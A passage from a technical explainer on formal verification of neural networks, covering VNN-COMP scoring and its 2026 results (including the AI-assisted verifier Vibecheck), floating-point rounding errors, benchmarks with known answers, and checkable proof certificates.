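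Splitting the input range brings the function closer to a straight line on each part. For tanh between −2 and 2, the two lines from CROWN's rule were 0.4 apart. After a split at 0, parallel lines about 0.28 apart are enough to bound each half. Further splits keep reducing the gap but never eliminate it, whereas a single split at 0 eliminates it for ReLU.

GenBaB covers sigmoid, tanh, sine and GeLU, a smooth activation common in transformers. It also handles products of two variables and has applications outside neural networks, such as calculating the flow of alternating current in a power grid. In the experiments of *Clip-and-Verify*, α,β-CROWN proved 59.0% of the properties in a vision transformer benchmark without clipping and 61.0% with it. The comparison includes no run without GenBaB's general splits, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

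### How VNN-COMP scores the tools

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines. Each team chooses its tool's settings and picks between machines of about equal price, for example one with 64 processor cores and no GPU or one with 32 cores and a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits normally add up to at most six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. A tool's total score is the sum of these scaled scores over all benchmarks.

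This scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. In 2026, one benchmark had 18 instances and another had 1,080. If the best tool solves every instance, each one is worth 5.6 points in the first benchmark and 0.09 in the second. A difference in total score therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of instances.

The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the others form an extended track. Earlier competitions also gave a bonus for speed. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the organisers dropped this bonus in 2025.

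### The placings from 2021 to 2026

α,β-CROWN has won every competition since 2021. The award certificate from VNN-COMP (2021) records the highest total score and first place in five categories. According to the *β-CROWN* code page, the tool solved the most instances on eight benchmarks that year and beat 11 other tools. The slides for *Clip-and-Verify* list it as the winner of every competition from 2021 to 2025. In 2025, it finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

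In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. The table lists the four leading tools and SuperSimple, a baseline that came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Properties proven | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

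The highest possible score was 2,400, so α,β-CROWN was the best tool, or close to it, on almost every benchmark. It solved about 94% of the instances. On the six benchmarks of the extended track, it scored all 600 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574. PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes and branch and bound, proved fewer properties than NeuralSAT but scored higher, because NeuralSAT entered fewer benchmarks and lost points for wrong answers.

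α,β-CROWN has won six times in a row, but these wins don't measure how fast the field is advancing, because the benchmarks and rules change each year. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. They also want to reduce how much teams tune their settings to particular benchmarks. NeuralSAT already runs without such tuning.

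### Vibecheck, a verifier written with an AI coding tool

The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI model what to build and letting it write most of the code.

Vibecheck combines known methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN, a mixed-integer solver, and star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow additional linear constraints on the noise symbols. It handles splits with a branch-and-bound solver on the GPU that Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new".

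It scored only 2.8% below α,β-CROWN and proved 35 fewer properties. The result suggests that a small team can now build a verifier close to the state of the art very quickly, though this may not be true of teams with less experience. Bak had already developed another verifier, nnenum, and is one of the competition's organisers, so he knew the methods and benchmarks well.

### What branching adds

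Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes to α,β-CROWN's results. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a minimal baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, all with auto_LiRPA. If none of these settles the property, it returns "unknown" instead of branching.

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. A simple attack can therefore find most counterexamples in the competition, but most proofs need more than a single optimised bound.

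The comparison exaggerates the effect of branching, partly because SuperSimple ran on the machine without a GPU and so had less computing power for back-substitution. The competition's statistics also count it in only 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. Kaulen had entered it for all of them, but the organisers leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance. α,β-CROWN also has cuts, clipping and a mixed-integer solver besides branching.

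The experiments with β-CROWN point in the same direction, though, since most of the images it certified on one MNIST network required splitting.

### Timeouts and network sizes

The competition's 94% success rate depends on which problems people submit. Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on a task of practical interest, certifying image classifiers trained for robustness. He trained six convolutional networks with a recent method that builds on IBP training, then ran the tool on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

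| Data and pixel change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

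Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. Although these are only 5% of the total, they leave it unclear whether the standard or the wide network is more robust to a pixel change of 2/255. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but if all the timed-out properties turned out to hold, it would reach 72.6% and the wide network 74.6%.

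Since Gowal and colleagues trained their networks in 2018, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 50.0% to 66.0% for pixel changes of up to 2/255, but only from 32.0% to 35.5% for changes of up to 8/255. Few verification attempts time out at 8/255, so a faster verifier could add at most 1.3 percentage points for the newer networks, and any further gain has to come from training.

The benchmark networks range from about 100 parameters, for the smallest network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, to 138 million, for the image classifier VGG16. The largest networks are special cases. VGG16 is used in only 18 instances. The networks in one family have up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero. Some image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have thousands of inputs,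 have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and the ACAS Xu networks have 13,000 each.

Verification is harder when a network controls a physical system, because a proof may have to cover the system's behavior over many time steps. Akinwande and colleagues wrote in 2026 that verifiers for these closed-loop systems cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics that autonomous vehicles and robots require.

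### Transformers and language models

By late 2026, researchers had extended verification to transformers, but only small ones. The two vision transformers in the competition have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. In this benchmark, verifiers try to prove robustness to pixel changes in 200 cases, with about 100 seconds for each. Transformers are harder to bound than convolutional networks of the same size because they multiply computed quantities by each other and use softmax, which turns scores into proportions.

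Xu and colleagues' 2020 experiment with synonyms used a small transformer that classifies sentences. In the competition's own text benchmark, safeNLP, verifiers check a network with about 4,000 parameters, not a transformer. The benchmark's developers use an existing language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, which they reduce to 30. The small network then sorts the sentences into two classes. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries.

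The verifier analyzes only this small classifier. For each sentence, the developers generate variants with the same meaning, for example by changing characters or rephrasing the whole sentence, and draw the smallest box around the resulting points. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, and therefore for all the generated variants. A new rephrasing may still land outside the box, because the proof does not constrain where Sentence-BERT maps it.

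The applications that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 benchmarks include no text-generating language models. They do cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint by NeuralSAT's developers that works towards enclosing the possible values inside large GPT models.

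## Rounding error, wrong answers and checkable proofs

The soundness theorems for linear bounds hold for real numbers. A computer works with floating-point numbers instead, which keep about seven decimal digits in the 32-bit format and about sixteen in the 64-bit format. After almost every addition or multiplication, the processor rounds the result to the nearest number that the format can represent. A positive lower bound from a verifier therefore proves the property only under three further conditions:

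- The verifier rounds safely, so that its lower bound never exceeds the network's true minimum.
- The deployed network computes the same function as the one the verifier analysed.
- The verifier's code carries out the method correctly, on the right network and the right property.

### How rounding can make a bound positive

The exact value of 100,000,000 − 1 − 100,000,000 + 0.5 is −0.5. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. If the processor adds from left to right, it rounds the first result back to 100,000,000, and the final sum is +0.5. If it cancels the two large numbers first, the sum is −0.5. If this sum were a lower bound on f, whether the verifier reports the property as proven would depend on the order of addition. In the 64-bit format both orders give −0.5, but large enough numbers cause the same error there.

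Back-substitution consists almost entirely of such sums. Their terms are usually far smaller, but there are many of them. By a standard estimate, adding n numbers in the 32-bit format causes an error of at most about n · 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,024 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, this bound is 0.006. The 64-bit format reduces the bound by a factor of about 500 million. The actual error is normally much smaller because the individual rounding errors partly cancel.

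Branch and bound closes a subdomain as soon as the bound is above zero, however slightly, so a small rounding error can close a subdomain that contains a counterexample. In a search with 100,000 leaves, this could happen at any of them. Researchers have shown that rounding makes verifiers answer wrongly on some networks.

### Outward rounding

A verifier can guard against rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimal digits, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval [0.333, 0.334]. In back-substitution, the coefficients A also need intervals, because multiplying A by the weights introduces rounding error too. The final lower bound is then no higher than the one exact arithmetic would give.

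This protection at least doubles the arithmetic and the memory for the coefficients, because each number is now stored as two endpoints. The intervals also widen from layer to layer, which loosens the bound a little. Standard GPU matrix routines round to the nearest floating-point number and add in whatever order is fastest, so a programmer who wants outward rounding has to write slower routines. Alternatively, the programmer can keep the fast routines and subtract a worst-case estimate of the error from the result.

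Singh and colleagues built outward rounding into DeepPoly from the start. The developers of PyRAT, the zonotope-based verifier, also claim floating-point soundness. In the description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues for the 2025 competition, the claim was unrestricted, and PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU and its developers claimed soundness only "on CPU", so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 results.

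The α,β-CROWN team lists 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic in its description but makes no claim there about rounding. The published theorems guarantee its proofs only for exact arithmetic. Users can make a false proof through rounding unlikely, though not impossible, by choosing the 64-bit format and treating bounds very close to zero as undecided.

### Rounding in the deployed network

The network also rounds when it runs. Its output can change slightly with the software, the processor or the number of inputs it handles at once, because each of these can change the order of the additions. So even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly could prove a property that holds in exact arithmetic but fails when the network runs.

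A safety margin solves this problem if the deployed network's output is known to stay within δ of the exact value of f throughout the box. Proving f > δ then also proves that the deployed network's output is positive. Properties A and B of the running example, whose true minimum is 0.5, would tolerate any δ below 0.5. Finding δ takes an error analysis that covers all inputs in the box, since a few test inputs could miss the worst case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* directly verifies the network's program code, including its rounding.

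Some changes to a network are too large to count as rounding. For example, developers often compress a network by storing its weights as 8-bit integers. The compressed network computes a different function, so it needs its own proof.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding can determine whether an input very close to the boundary is a counterexample, so the organisers of VNN-COMP need a rule for such cases. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. Suppose the true minimum of f is 0.00005. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input at the minimum would pass as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

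For 2026 they made the rules stricter. The input must lie exactly within the specified region, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it themselves, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for running neural networks, on a CPU. For a property f > 0, the result determines how they treat the counterexample:

- If f ≤ 0, it is valid, and any tool that returned "proven" receives the penalty for a wrong answer.
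- If f is positive but at most 0.0001, the tool that found it escapes a penalty, but so do the tools that proved the property.
- If f is larger, the answer is incorrect.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output isn't the exact value of f. Fixing the runtime version makes the decisions reproducible, but another implementation could lead to a different decision in a borderline case.

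### Tests with known answers

A false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample, which makes results on the competition's vision transformer benchmark hard to check. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the benchmark's 200 properties and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that came tenth overall, returned "proven" for all 200. This is surprising, because ACT proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's answers may be correct, but the vision transformer benchmark's developers had removed the instances for which a strong PGD attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining ones may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT received full marks, which accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points α,β-CROWN missed in the regular track.

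Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to expose such errors. It contains planted counterexamples that strong attacks miss, so a verifier usually has to compute bounds, and if it then returns "proven", it has made a mistake. The networks include fully connected, convolutional and vision transformer models with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations, so the tests cover many parts of a verifier's code. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the competition's version of it.

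Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark from 3-SAT formulas whose answers are known. The benchmark converts 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables each, into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula is satisfiable. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, solved all 100 instances correctly.

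An easier test, which needs no special benchmark, is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron's value lies within its computed bounds. If a verifier gave z1 in the running example an upper bound of 1.5, a single run at (1, 1), where z1 = 2, would expose the error. ACT includes such a check.

These tests cannot show that a verifier is free of bugs, because they cover particular networks and a tool may still fail on others.

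### The incorrect results of 2026

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one in the regular track.

| Tool | Incorrect, or counterexample missing | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Most benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
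| ACT | 10 | 7 on a distribution shift benchmark, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | An image generation benchmark |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Many of these may not be false proofs. Agate's developer says a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. For NeuralSAT, the published tables don't separate false proofs from counterexamples that were missing or failed the check. Other tools found valid counterexamples on the eight SoundnessBench instances, so either explanation is possible.

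The single penalty against α,β-CROWN was probably for a rejected counterexample. The organisers penalise a proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. No tool did so for this instance, and the results table lists the correct answer as unknown, so a "proven" answer from α,β-CROWN would not have been penalised.

SuperSimple's 14 errors show how rounding could matter. In SAT ReLU, a counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1, and a second output of the network is positive if any input has another value. An attack that stops with an input at 0.99 therefore returns an invalid counterexample. But the second output is exactly 0 at a true counterexample, so even a tiny upward error in its lower bound would produce a false proof. The table doesn't show whether SuperSimple's errors were invalid counterexamples or false proofs.

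A low penalty count is weak evidence of soundness. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and returns "proven" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox returned "proven" for 204 properties in the regular track but received only two penalties.

### What a checkable proof would contain

A counterexample is easy to check, but Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that the answer "proven" normally comes with no evidence. Trusting that answer means trusting the verifier, which may have more than 20,000 lines of code. It could instead write out a proof, also called a certificate, for a much smaller program to check.

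For a run of branch and bound with β-CROWN, the certificate could contain:

- the tree of splits
- the slopes behind the pre-activation bounds
- the values of α and β for each leaf.

The checker needs no optimiser or branching heuristic. It first confirms that the two branches of every split fix opposite signs of the same neuron, which ensures that the leaves cover the whole input region. It then recomputes the pre-activation bounds, because the lines that replace the ReLUs depend on them. At each leaf, it checks that every α is between 0 and 1 and that no β is negative, does one back-substitution in exact or outward-rounded arithmetic, and confirms that the resulting bound is positive.

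For property B with z1 split, the certificate has two leaves, each with α2 = β = 1/2, and the checker computes a bound of 0.5 at both. The proof can survive even if the verifier rounded carelessly when it found these values. For example, if it stored β = 0.4999 for the leaf with z1 ≥ 0, the checker would get a bound of 0.4998, which is still enough for the proof. Any valid α and β give a correct bound, so errors in the search cannot make the bound incorrect, and only the checker's arithmetic has to be safe.

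Such a certificate can be large. On the CIFAR-10 network Base, β-CROWN with FSB visited an average of about 208,000 subdomains per property, and about half the subdomains in a finished tree are leaves. With up to 3,172 slopes per leaf at four bytes each, the certificate could reach 1.3 GB. Rounding each slope to one byte would reduce this to 0.33 GB and loosen the bounds only slightly. Checking should take much less work than searching, because the search computes up to 20 bounds for every subdomain, while the checker computes one per leaf.

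If the verifier uses cutting planes, the certificate must also prove each cut, because an invalid cut can remove a real counterexample. For cuts that BICCOS derives from a closed subdomain, the certificate could cite the proof for that subdomain. A mixed-integer solver would have to record how it derived its cuts.

### Proof production in practice

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Marabou, a verifier that grew out of Reluplex, can already produce proofs. Each proof is a tree of case splits, and each leaf lists multipliers that combine inequalities into a contradiction. For property A, in the leaf where z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, fA = 2.5 − 2x1. A counterexample would need 2.5 − 2x1 ≤ 0, and the input region requires x1 − 1 ≤ 0. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false, so the leaf contains no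 counterexample. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the whole proof for this leaf and play the same role as β.

Marabou's checker mostly traverses the tree and computes such linear combinations. It never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable than the verifier's. If rounding has caused Marabou to produce an incorrect proof, the check fails at one of the leaves and the user receives a warning.

The main drawback is that the proofs are extremely large, because they store the many intermediate facts Marabou derives while it searches, such as tighter bounds on single neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents algorithms that remove unnecessary parts. The best one reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. Producing proofs can also slow down the search, since verifiers have to switch off optimisations that their proof format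 doesn't support, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Elboher, Isac and colleagues, who wrote that paper, are working on a way to prove the property on a smaller, simplified network, which should give more compact proofs.

Duong and colleagues, who also develop NeuralSAT, propose a proof format called APTP. A common format would let one checker check proofs from several verifiers. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

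### Verifying the checker

A checker can have bugs too, but it is small enough to verify. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this as the main advantage of certificates, since proving a fast verifier correct is usually infeasible. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and written in C++, so users still have to trust its code and its floating-point arithmetic.

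Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, therefore rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra can compute with exact numbers, which removes rounding from the check, and the theorem prover can establish that the checker accepts only valid proofs. However, this makes checking slower. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users speed it up by choosing faster data structures that the prover had not verified, or by accepting parts of a proof without checking them.

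Even a verified checker can accept a correct proof of the wrong property if it misreads the specification. This was a practical risk in the competition because the first version of VNN-LIB, the file format for specifications, had no precisely defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with parsers for several programming languages. All the benchmarks in the 2026 regular track were available in the new format, though some tools switched to the old version when they didn't support a construct in the new one.
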